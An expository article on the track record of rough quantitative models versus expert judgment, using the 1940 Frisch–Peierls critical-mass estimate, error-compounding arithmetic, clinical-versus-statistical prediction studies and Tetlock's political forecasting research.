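# How reliable rough quantitative models have been on questions without established paradigms

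## Rough models, expert judgment and how forecasts are scored

A rough quantitative model is a calculation with few inputs, some of them guessed, whose steps a reader can check by hand or in a small spreadsheet. People use these models when they need a number that no accepted theory supplies, such as the cost of a technology in twenty years or the date when machines will match human abilities. The usual alternative is expert judgment, an estimate that specialists make from their own knowledge rather than from a stated formula. Forecasters have used both methods on energy, economic growth, computing power and artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

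### The Frisch–Peierls estimate of 1940

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need. This isotope makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and nobody had yet isolated a gram of it. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the mass at which the lump produces neutrons as fast as it loses them.

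Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, needed four assumptions. They took 2.3 as the number of neutrons that each fission releases, a figure with two independent determinations behind it. They assumed that neutrons do not scatter appreciably off the nuclei, so that practically every collision causes a fission. They put the density of the metal at 15 grams per cubic centimetre. And they guessed the fission cross-section, the effective target area of one nucleus, at 10⁻²³ square centimetres, or 10 barns. An equation that Peierls had published in 1939 turns the first two assumptions into a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, which is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The rest is arithmetic:

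- nuclei per cubic centimetre: n = (15 / 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²²
- mean free path: 1 / (n × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm
- critical radius: 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm
- critical mass: (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 g

The modern value for a bare sphere is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The error came from using a cross-section about eight times today's best figure of about 1.2 barns. Because the mass in this calculation varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, that eightfold error becomes a five-hundredfold error in the mass. Using too low a density and neglecting scattering partly offset it.

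Accounts differ on where the 10 barns came from. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suspects that a Paris measurement of a different quantity, the total cross-section of natural uranium, influenced the value. Peierls, in the Nuclear Museum's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, recorded in 1979, thought that he and Frisch had taken Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's fission theory too literally. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the value a conjecture. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is the harshest, describing a hypothetical cross-section twenty times the known one and a disregard for scattering that physicists already knew to be large. Merle Tuve's group in Washington had published measurements that imply about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, but Frisch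 and Peierls seem to have been unaware of them.

The formula proved more reliable than its inputs. Los Alamos physicists used a close variant of it from 1943, with scattering restored. Chadwick finds that with modern inputs this version gives a critical mass of 55 kilograms, about 20 per cent too high. Reed, in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the 1940 analysis "fundamentally sound".

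Few physicists at the time expected a usable bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what physicists said in 1939. Leo Szilard wrote in March that a fast-neutron bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, and Albert Einstein repeated the warning in his letter to President Roosevelt. Bohr thought it preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, felt that a bomb could not be made. Peierls recalled that intuition alone would have led him and Frisch to guess that the critical mass was several tons.

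These were estimates of different numbers. Frisch's main contribution was to ask about a large quantity of the pure isotope, an idea Peierls remembered as close to science fiction. Bohr accepted that pure uranium-235 could explode but objected that separating it would take the entire efforts of a country. He judged the cost better than Frisch and Peierls did. They had in mind a separation plant costing as much as a battleship, and the American project cost two billion dollars.

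The practical question in 1940 was whether the critical mass was kilograms or tons, since an aircraft could carry kilograms and no wartime plant was likely to produce tons. The difference between 0.6 and 46 kilograms did not affect the answer. According to Peierls, the British committee on uranium had just concluded that nothing useful was possible during the war and was about to disband. The memorandum revived the work. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, saw that the cross-section was far above Tuve's result and set up a programme to measure it. In 1941 the government's MAUD Committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable.

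Frisch and Peierls were partly lucky. If they had used Tuve's 0.4 barns in their calculation, they would have got about nine tonnes and might well have dropped the subject. Had their estimate been 77 times too high, rather than 77 times too low, it would have been three and a half tonnes. Their conclusion survived because they erred on the low side, away from the mass at which a bomb would have been impractical. The error was still serious for anyone planning a factory. They reckoned that 100,000 separation tubes would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, the one-kilogram bomb they suggested would take ten days, and 46 kilograms would take fifteen months.

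Their estimate of the explosive energy was much closer to the yields of real bombs, but it was for a sphere that would not have exploded. They calculated that 4.7 kilograms would release the equivalent of about 10,000 tons of TNT, and *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) puts this within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs. A bare sphere of that mass, however, is only a tenth of the critical mass.

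A more accurate estimate did not guarantee a bomb either. A report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that contains the true value. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) connects that report with Heisenberg, who on other occasions mentioned figures from ten kilograms to several tons. According to Peierls, Heisenberg later said that the Germans saw a bomb was possible but judged the effort too great for wartime.

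### Four kinds of rough model

The critical-mass estimate is a product of guessed factors. Such a model breaks an unknown quantity into parts that people can estimate separately, Q = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, with factors raised to powers where the geometry requires it. A critic can dispute one factor without disputing the others, as James Chadwick did with the 10-barn cross-section. However, errors in the factors also multiply.

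Trend extrapolation needs only a starting value y₀ and a measured past rate of change g. The forecast for t years ahead is y₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ. For example, a price that falls by 10 per cent a year halves in about six and a half years, and the forecast is that it will keep halving at that interval. The formula includes no reason for the rate to hold, and if the process behind the trend changes (a structural break), the past rate becomes a poor guide. Trends can also be measured against variables other than time. Wright's law, for instance, ties the fall in cost to cumulative production.

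A growth equation makes the rate of growth depend on the size already reached. A common form is dy/dt = a × y¹⁺ᵇ, where a and b are fitted constants and a is positive. If b is zero, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. In Frisch and Peierls's calculation of the neutron chain reaction, for example, the number of neutrons multiplies by e (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second. If b is above zero, the percentage rate rises with size. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite time, 1/(a × b × y₀ᵇ) after the start, where y₀ is the starting size. Whether the equation produces such a curve depends on the fitted value of b, and no physical quantity can follow one all the way to infinity.

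The small economic model has a few equations that determine several quantities together. A typical core is Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ, where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. If α is one third, 3 per cent more capital yields about 1 per cent more output. With a rule for how much of their income people save, the model can also project capital and output year by year. Economists can estimate α from national accounts. To estimate what happens if machines take over most labour, they have to guess some of the parameters, which makes the model as rough as the other kinds, though it may look less rough.

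Many forecasts combine these methods. For example, a forecast that multiplies several estimates can take one from a trend in the price of computing and another, spending, from an economic model.

### Questions without an established paradigm

A question lacks an established paradigm when researchers have no generally accepted theory or method for answering it and few past cases to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts forecasting advanced AI with weather forecasting and macroeconomic modelling, where rival groups have refined their models for decades. Only a few individuals and teams forecast advanced AI from computing power, and the events they predict are too rare to give regular feedback on who is well calibrated.

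By this standard Frisch and Peierls had a fairly easy problem. No one had built a bomb, but the theory of how neutrons spread through matter was fairly well developed, and laboratories could measure the uncertain factor. By the summer of 1941 new measurements had moved the British estimate to between 9 and 43 kilograms. One of the uncertain factors in AI forecasting is the computational capacity of the human brain, which no laboratory experiment can settle in the same way. The success of 1940 is evidence about rough models whose inputs can be checked, and it applies only partly to the harder questions.

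On such questions it is also unclear who the experts are. They could be specialists in parts of the problem, people with a proven forecasting record, or the few who have spent a long time on the question itself. These groups overlap less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a researcher can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that separated its 169 participants into 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* asks why AI has no robust expert consensus, and puts "experts" in quotation marks in its title. In 1940 Bohr knew more about fission than almost anyone, and Tizard advised the government on what science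 could do in war, but Frisch and Peierls had thought about a mass of pure uranium-235. A claim that a model beat the experts, or lost to them, means little unless one knows which of these groups gave the estimates.

Models and judgment are also hard to separate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, describes judgment as reasoning that combines unstructured data, past experience and logical thinking. Frisch reasoned this way when he settled on 10 barns. In practice, the comparison is often between specialists who judge the final answer directly and specialists who judge the parts and calculate the answer from them.

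### Three scores

The error of a central estimate is best expressed as a ratio, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. The difference between them is misleading when a quantity might span several orders of magnitude. Estimates of 0.6 and 91 kilograms both miss the critical mass by about 45 kilograms, but the first is off by a factor of 77 and the second by a factor of two. For dates, the ratio has to compare waiting times from the day of the forecast. If someone in 2020 expects an event in 2030 and it happens in 2025, the forecast is off by a factor of two.

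Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within a forecaster's ranges. It should match the confidence the forecaster stated. Someone who gives twenty ranges with 90 per cent confidence in each should capture about eighteen outcomes; capturing only ten shows overconfidence. The width of the ranges also matters, because anyone can capture every outcome by making them uselessly wide.

The third score is the direction of error across many forecasts. Errors that scatter evenly above and below the truth tend to cancel in an average. If most errors fall on one side, the forecasters share a bias, and averaging more of their forecasts will not remove it.

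The wartime estimates of the critical mass, which Chadwick gathered from the archives, can be scored in all three ways against 46 kilograms:

| Estimate | Central value (kg) | Error | Range (kg) | Range contains 46? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 | 77 times too low | none | – |
| MAUD Committee, summer 1941 | 9 | 5 times too low | 9–43 | no |
| US National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | none | – | 2–100 | yes |
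| Breit and Oppenheimer, February 1942 | 5 | 9 times too low | none | – |
| Tolman, March 1943 | 30 | 1.5 times too low | 15–45 | no |
| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 60 | 1.3 times too high | none | – |

The central values improved as measurements came in, though not steadily. Oppenheimer's was the closest, partly by chance. Chadwick finds that the inputs Oppenheimer listed give 77 kilograms, not 60, and that errors in the nuclear data were cancelling one another. Only the Academy's range contains the true value, and its upper end is fifty times its lower end. Tolman's range misses by one kilogram. None of these ranges has a stated probability, so it is impossible to check whether they contained the true value as often as they should have. Four of the five central values are too low, but this is weak evidence of bias, because five coin tosses land with at least four on the same side more than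 a third of the time. The estimates were also not independent, since later groups used much the same cross-sections. The direction of error becomes informative only with many forecasts from separate sources.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast states what will happen or what a measurement will find, while a conditional projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold. Frisch and Peierls wrote the critical-mass passage as a conditional projection, in which the mass is 600 grams if there is no appreciable scattering and the cross-section is 10 barns. That projection was about right, since the later Los Alamos formula gives 440 grams for the same inputs. But their readers needed a forecast, and the figure was wrong by a factor of 77 when read as one.

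An old model's forecast can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model itself was. It is unfair to fault a projection of energy demand because the economy grew more slowly than its makers assumed, but too generous to excuse every miss that way. Choosing plausible assumptions was part of the job, and a government that built power stations based on the projection paid for the whole error. A scorer can separate the two sources of error by rerunning the model with the correct inputs. With the modern cross-section and density, the 1940 rule of 0.8 mean free paths gives about 190 kilograms. The guessed inputs made the original answer about 300 times too low, and the rule itself made it 4 times too high.

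## Why a simple model can beat an expert, and how it fails

Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, so they didn't need another uncertain number. People who build rough models often have to choose between leaving out something real and adding an input that nobody knows well. Statisticians have a theory of when leaving something out makes a model more accurate.

### Why fewer parameters can predict better

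Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over all the samples of data a forecaster might get. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the random variation in the outcomes themselves, which no model can remove. A model with many parameters can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

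Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Curves of higher degree, which have more parameters, always fitted the sample better, but degree-4 curves predicted new observations best. They then invented a location whose true temperature pattern was a degree-3 curve. Degree-2 curves predicted its temperatures better than degree-10 curves did, even though only the degree-10 curves could take the shape of the true pattern.

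Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the exact condition for linear regression. Leaving out q variables that really matter improves the predictions when

q × σ² > S

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and S is the part of the omitted effect that the remaining variables cannot reproduce, squared and summed across the sample. Omitting variables therefore helps when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are weak, the variables overlap heavily or the sample is small.

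Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly measurements of a quantity that roughly doubles every year, each with a random error of 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26 per cent). A straight line fitted to the logarithms has two parameters, and a curve with a third can also capture acceleration. In a forecast ten years past the last measurement, the random errors typically throw the line off by a factor of 1.5 and the curve by a factor of 8. If growth is really accelerating, the line is also biased. But by Shmueli's condition, the line is still expected to forecast better unless annual growth rises from about 82 per cent to more than 118 per cent within the ten years of data. With twenty years of data, a rise from 93 to 106 per cent is enough to justify the curve. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) makes the more general point that the complex model eventually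 predicts better as the data accumulate.

Machine learning has produced an exception. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) surveys models with more parameters than data points. Error on new cases peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of data points, and can then fall to its lowest level as more parameters are added. But those new cases usually come from the same source as the training data, whereas a forecast for ten years ahead goes beyond the data it is based on.

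Simplifying can also go wrong. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that only some biases reduce variance by more than the error they add, and Gigerenzer and Brighton describe choosing a simple model as a bet on which patterns will occur. A straight line does badly if growth is accelerating fast. The argument for simplicity also applies only loosely when a forecaster guesses the parameters instead of fitting them to a sample. The variance is then how much equally informed guessers would disagree, and each extra factor gives them more to disagree about.

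### Noise and compounding in expert judgment

Experts' forecasts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) measured this variation, or noise, in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They scored forecasters by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. In most of their comparisons, removing all the noise would have cut the error score by about half. Removing bias and supplying full information would have removed the other half.

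The organisers designed one intervention, a course in probabilistic reasoning, to reduce bias. Among people who worked alone, it improved accuracy by reducing noise and left bias and information almost unchanged. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague verbal hunches into numbers. Anyone who builds a rough model has to do the same.

A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it removes the noise that enters when a person combines the evidence, though any noise in guessed inputs remains. A group of experts can get much of the same benefit by averaging their forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A model that beats a single expert may therefore lose to the average of twenty experts. The tournament figures describe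 forecasts made a month before the answer was known, and noise may matter more or less in forecasts that look decades ahead.

People also handle compound growth badly. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 Swiss students that a country had 974 infections, in most cases growing by 26 per cent a day or doubling every three days. The group given the daily percentage had a median estimate of 15,000 infections after 30 days, but the correct answer is about a million. Adding the first day's increase thirty times gives about 8,600, so the typical estimate was much closer to linear growth than to exponential growth. The group given the doubling time did better, with a median of 256,000.

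Specialists make the same mistake. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found in four experiments that both groups clearly underestimated the effect of economic growth rates above 1 per cent, though experts did so by less. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports the error even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

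Anyone with a calculator can avoid this error, which is the strongest argument for extrapolating trends instead of relying on intuition. In the experiments, however, participants are told that growth will continue at a given rate. In a real forecast the rate may fall, and then a careless linear forecast can be more accurate than a correctly compounded one. People also sometimes overestimate change, as most groups in the intelligence tournament did when they gave too high a probability to departures from the status quo.

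### How errors combine in a product

If an estimate Q is the product of n guessed factors, log Q is the sum of their logarithms, so the errors add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each guess is uncertain by a factor of k, meaning the truth has about a two-thirds chance of lying between the guess divided by k and the guess multiplied by k. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical error in log Q is √n times the typical error in the logarithm of one factor. Q is then uncertain by a factor of k^√n. For five factors and k = 3, that is 3^√5, or about 12.

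If the errors are fully correlated, so that a forecaster who is too high on one factor is equally too high on all of them, nothing cancels and the uncertainty is 3⁵ = 243. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors, the exponent is √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)):

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of a product of five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 27 |
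| 0.5 | 70 |
| 1 | 243 |

A factor raised to a power, like the cross-section in the 1940 estimate, acts like several fully correlated factors.

When one person guesses every factor, the guesses are unlikely to be fully independent. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors. Published answers span eleven orders of magnitude, and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that they seem to depend heavily on whether the person making the estimate is an optimist or a pessimist. Someone who is optimistic about life on other planets is probably also optimistic about intelligence and about how long civilisations last.

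Full correlation is implausible too, because the factors concern different subjects and astronomers can measure some of them. Sandberg and colleagues also created artificial estimates by drawing each factor at random from the published values. These varied more than the real estimates and had a lower tail of more than 30 orders of magnitude. If each author's guesses were strongly correlated, the real estimates would probably have varied more than the artificial ones, although many random draws will also reach extremes that a few dozen papers do not. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 seems a sensible assumption for a single guesser, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of 27 to 70.

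Errors can also offset one another because someone who already has a total in mind raises one factor after lowering another. The product then looks stable, but it only reproduces that person's direct guess of the total.

Splitting a question into parts therefore helps only if a direct guess would be worse than the product of the parts. Psychologists have tested this condition in experiments on decomposition. A specialist who can guess the total to within a factor of 10 gains nothing by multiplying five guesses that are each good to within a factor of 3. The most uncertain factor matters most. If one factor is uncertain by a factor of 100 and four others by a factor of 2, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 120. Knowing the other four exactly would only reduce that to 100.

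Multiplying only the best guesses hides how uncertain the result is. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine made-up factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, whose product is the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Multiplying the nine central values of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 with intelligent life on average, and the chance of having none would be essentially zero. When they drew the factors at random from their full ranges, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21 per cent of the time. Intuition is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) describes laboratory experiments on growth with random shocks, which multiply in the same way. Participants thought the spread of outcomes was much narrower than it was.

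### From a gap to a date

Many forecasts ask when a growing quantity will reach a threshold. Let the quantity start at y₀ and grow by g orders of magnitude a year, and let the threshold be y*. The waiting time T satisfies y₀ × 10^(g × T) = y*. Taking logarithms gives

T = log₁₀(y* / y₀) / g = G / g

where G is the gap in orders of magnitude. For example, a gap of six orders that closes at half an order a year takes twelve years. The biological anchors model of 2020, a forecast of advanced AI from computing power, applies this formula to uncertain thresholds.

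An error in the rate g scales the whole waiting time, so if the true g is half the assumed value, the event takes 24 years instead of 12. An error of one order of magnitude in G moves the date by only 1/g years, so if the threshold is ten times higher than assumed, the event arrives in year 14.

In this example, if a threshold were calculated from the five factors above, the date of reaching it would be uncertain by about two years if the errors were independent and by about five if they were fully correlated. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of a threshold and fairly sure of the date, but only if the trend is fast and its rate is well known. For a cost that falls by 10 per cent a year, g is about 0.046, and a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 22 years. A tenfold error also matters a great deal when the gap is small. If G is one, the error either doubles the wait or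 means that the threshold has already been reached.

Several trends can close the same gap, and their rates add. Suppose that in the twelve-year example, cheaper hardware contributes 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and rising budgets contribute 0.2. If budgets never grow, the wait is 20 years. Even when the process behind a trend stays the same, a rate estimated from a few years of noisy data is imprecise, and Farmer and Lafond have derived a formula for how fast the resulting errors grow.

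People also seem to find dates easier than quantities. When Schonger and Sele asked other students how long the infections would take to reach a million, the median answer, 30 days, was correct.

### Five kinds of failure

A **wrong input** is often the easiest failure to repair, because the model still works once someone corrects the number. But small probabilities are much harder to check than a cross-section, which physicists could measure. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, a 2024 essay, the professional forecaster Hickman describes estimating whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. She listed the ways he could lose the post within months, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability and combined them. She got a 72 per cent chance that he would stay, while other forecasters averaged 94 per cent, and he did stay. Hickman's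 explanation is that one can always think of another unlikely event, and that its probability is very hard to guess. She had also treated the events as independent, although some of them, such as retirement and a coup, are mutually exclusive.

A model will make an event look too likely if it omits one of the conditions the event requires, and too unlikely if it omits one of the ways the event could happen. Varying the inputs to see how the answer changes will not reveal the missing factor, because this tests only the factors already in the model. An outside critic is more likely to notice it.

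A **structural break** makes a correct measurement of the past misleading. In the twelve-year example, suppose that budgets stop growing after four years. By then the trend has covered two of the six orders of magnitude, and the other four take thirteen more years at the slower rate, so the event arrives in year 17 instead of year 12. The best protection is to ask what has kept the trend going. A comment on *arithmetic models better than you think*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that watching anvils fall, however many times, won't justify a forecast about apples without some understanding of why things fall.

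The same comment gives an example of a **wrong link** between the measured quantity and the one that matters. Chickenpox patients with visible blisters do worse, so a doctor who knew only that correlation might try to treat the disease by covering the blisters with makeup. A forecast of computing power could likewise be right and still mislead about what AI systems can do. A back-test, which applies a forecasting rule to old data and compares the result with what followed, can miss this failure if it checks only the measured quantity.

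Finally, a forecaster may have **chosen the model because they liked its answer**. Hickman estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 16.1 per cent using six conditions from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and at 1.7 per cent using a colleague's division into motive, means and opportunity. Both structures seemed plausible to her, so a less scrupulous forecaster could have published only the estimate they preferred. The formulas for combining errors do not cover this ninefold difference, because they assume a fixed structure. Hickman's advice is to try several decompositions, average them and then rely on intuition. Averaging limits the forecaster's freedom to choose an answer, but relying on intuition restores some of it. Readers are better protected if the forecaster publishes every version, including the rejected ones.

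### Does a number give false precision?

Critics of rough models object that arithmetic makes a guess seem more authoritative than it should. Hickman, who builds such models herself, warns that "just because there's math doesn't make it right." People also tend to repeat a figure without its assumptions, as could easily have happened with the 600-gram figure from 1940. Sandberg and colleagues argue that anyone who enters a single value for each factor implicitly claims to be certain of it. They say that calling the answer an order-of-magnitude estimate does not excuse this when the inputs are uncertain by far more than an order of magnitude.

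Defenders reply that people who decline to calculate still rely on an estimate, with the same guesses hidden inside it. When Tizard felt that a bomb could not be made, he may have assumed that the critical mass was huge or that a separation plant was impossible to build. A colleague who knew that one of these assumptions was wrong could not have told whether correcting it would change the conclusion. Verbal estimates also hide disagreement. In the 1960s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to translate the phrases in intelligence reports into probabilities. Hickman recounts that "probable" could mean 30 per cent to one reader and 80 per cent to another.

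The reply is only partly right, because an expert's estimate need not contain the same guesses as a model. An engineer who says a project will take ten years may be remembering similar projects and may have no opinion about any of the model's factors. Those memories could be better evidence than the guesses in the model. The reply also doesn't address readers who put too much trust in precise figures. Hickman's estimate of 16.1 per cent has three significant figures, but another reasonable model structure gave an answer about a ninth as large. A numerical range, such as "between 2 and 20 per cent", would have been a more honest summary.

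So this is a good objection to giving single figures without ranges, but a weak objection to doing the calculation. Writing down numbers also makes some mistakes easier to find. Carlsmith originally put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that anyone would develop the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 per cent. Together these imply about a 92 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems were developed. He realised that he would not be nearly that confident, and revised his estimate. If he had written only that the systems were likely and a catastrophe unlikely, he would not have had this figure to check.

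## Large comparisons of formulas, estimates and experts

Hickman's ninefold gap between two models of AI risk is one forecaster's experience. Researchers need many predictions from both formulas and specialists, and a record of what happened, to find out how often the formulas do better. Social scientists began making such comparisons in the 1920s, mostly of predictions about prisoners, patients and students.

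### Clinical and statistical prediction

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the earliest comparison they knew of, from 1928. For each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for everyone.

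A 1941 study by Wittman came closer to a rough quantitative model, because its weights were guesses based on the importance that earlier studies gave each variable. Wittman scored schizophrenia patients on 30 variables before electroshock therapy. Some of the variables were impressionistic, such as a judgment of character type. In the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 81 per cent of the 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for 45 per cent. Staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

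The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula was at least as accurate in every study. Grove and four colleagues then searched for every such comparison on health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s, and gave their full analysis in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They found 136 studies, and counted a method as better only if it led by roughly the difference between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 64 were ties.

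In most studies the clinicians had an advantage, because they had all of the formula's information and more. No study gave the formula extra information. The clinicians' experience and training made almost no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some area in which clinicians excelled, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

However, mechanical prediction was only about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and nearly half of the studies found no difference of practical importance. Grove and Meehl would count these ties in the formula's favour because it costs less. Lower cost is a good reason for a hospital with thousands of patients to prefer the formula, but a poor reason for a government that needs a single estimate.

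### How crude the weights can be

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested how much a formula's weights matter. He and Bernard Corrigan put the variables on a common scale, gave each the right sign, and added them up with either equal or random weights. They compared both versions with human judges and with regression weights fitted to part of the data. The scores in the table are correlations with the outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

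| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the judges. Equal weights did better, and beat the fitted weights in every study except the patient study, which had the most data. This is another example of the trade-off between bias and variance. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights. The patient study had 78 observations per variable, and the study of grades had nine. The last row is weaker evidence than the others, because Dawes could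 use only 23 of the 111 students to measure the admissions committee's accuracy.

Experts still have to choose the variables and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks people do this well but combine the variables badly. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

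Some of Dawes's examples are less convincing. He notes that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 48 of 60 firms as solvent or bankrupt, while 43 loan officers averaged 44 correct. But he chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, and a forecaster would have had to choose it in advance.

Critics also objected that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given him a reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people do. One possible reason is that a person can notice a change that the formula doesn't account for. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg can correct the prediction. The clinicians in the 136 studies often had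 extra information of this kind but rarely gained from it, perhaps because people see such exceptions much more often than they occur.

### Political experts and the rule of "more of the same"

Structural breaks are more common in politics than in parole. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people whose work involved political or economic prediction, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives the totals as 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between.

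*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

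Formal statistical models did best. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins identifies them as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. Such models need historical data. *Book review* (2006) says it is easy to guess how Tetlock built one for inflation, but hard to see how anyone would build one for the end of apartheid. The models' success is therefore good evidence about variables with a long record, but only weak evidence about unprecedented events.

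Tetlock also found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. The worst forecasters, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The better ones, the foxes, drew on many sources and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule. That rule was simpler than any hedgehog's method and still beat most hedgehogs, so their trouble seems to have been confidence in a theory rather than reliance on one simple tool, which rough models share. Someone who trusts a single growth equation can still make the hedgehogs' mistake.

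The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had asked hard questions in this comparison, so experts got no credit for what they reliably know. Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

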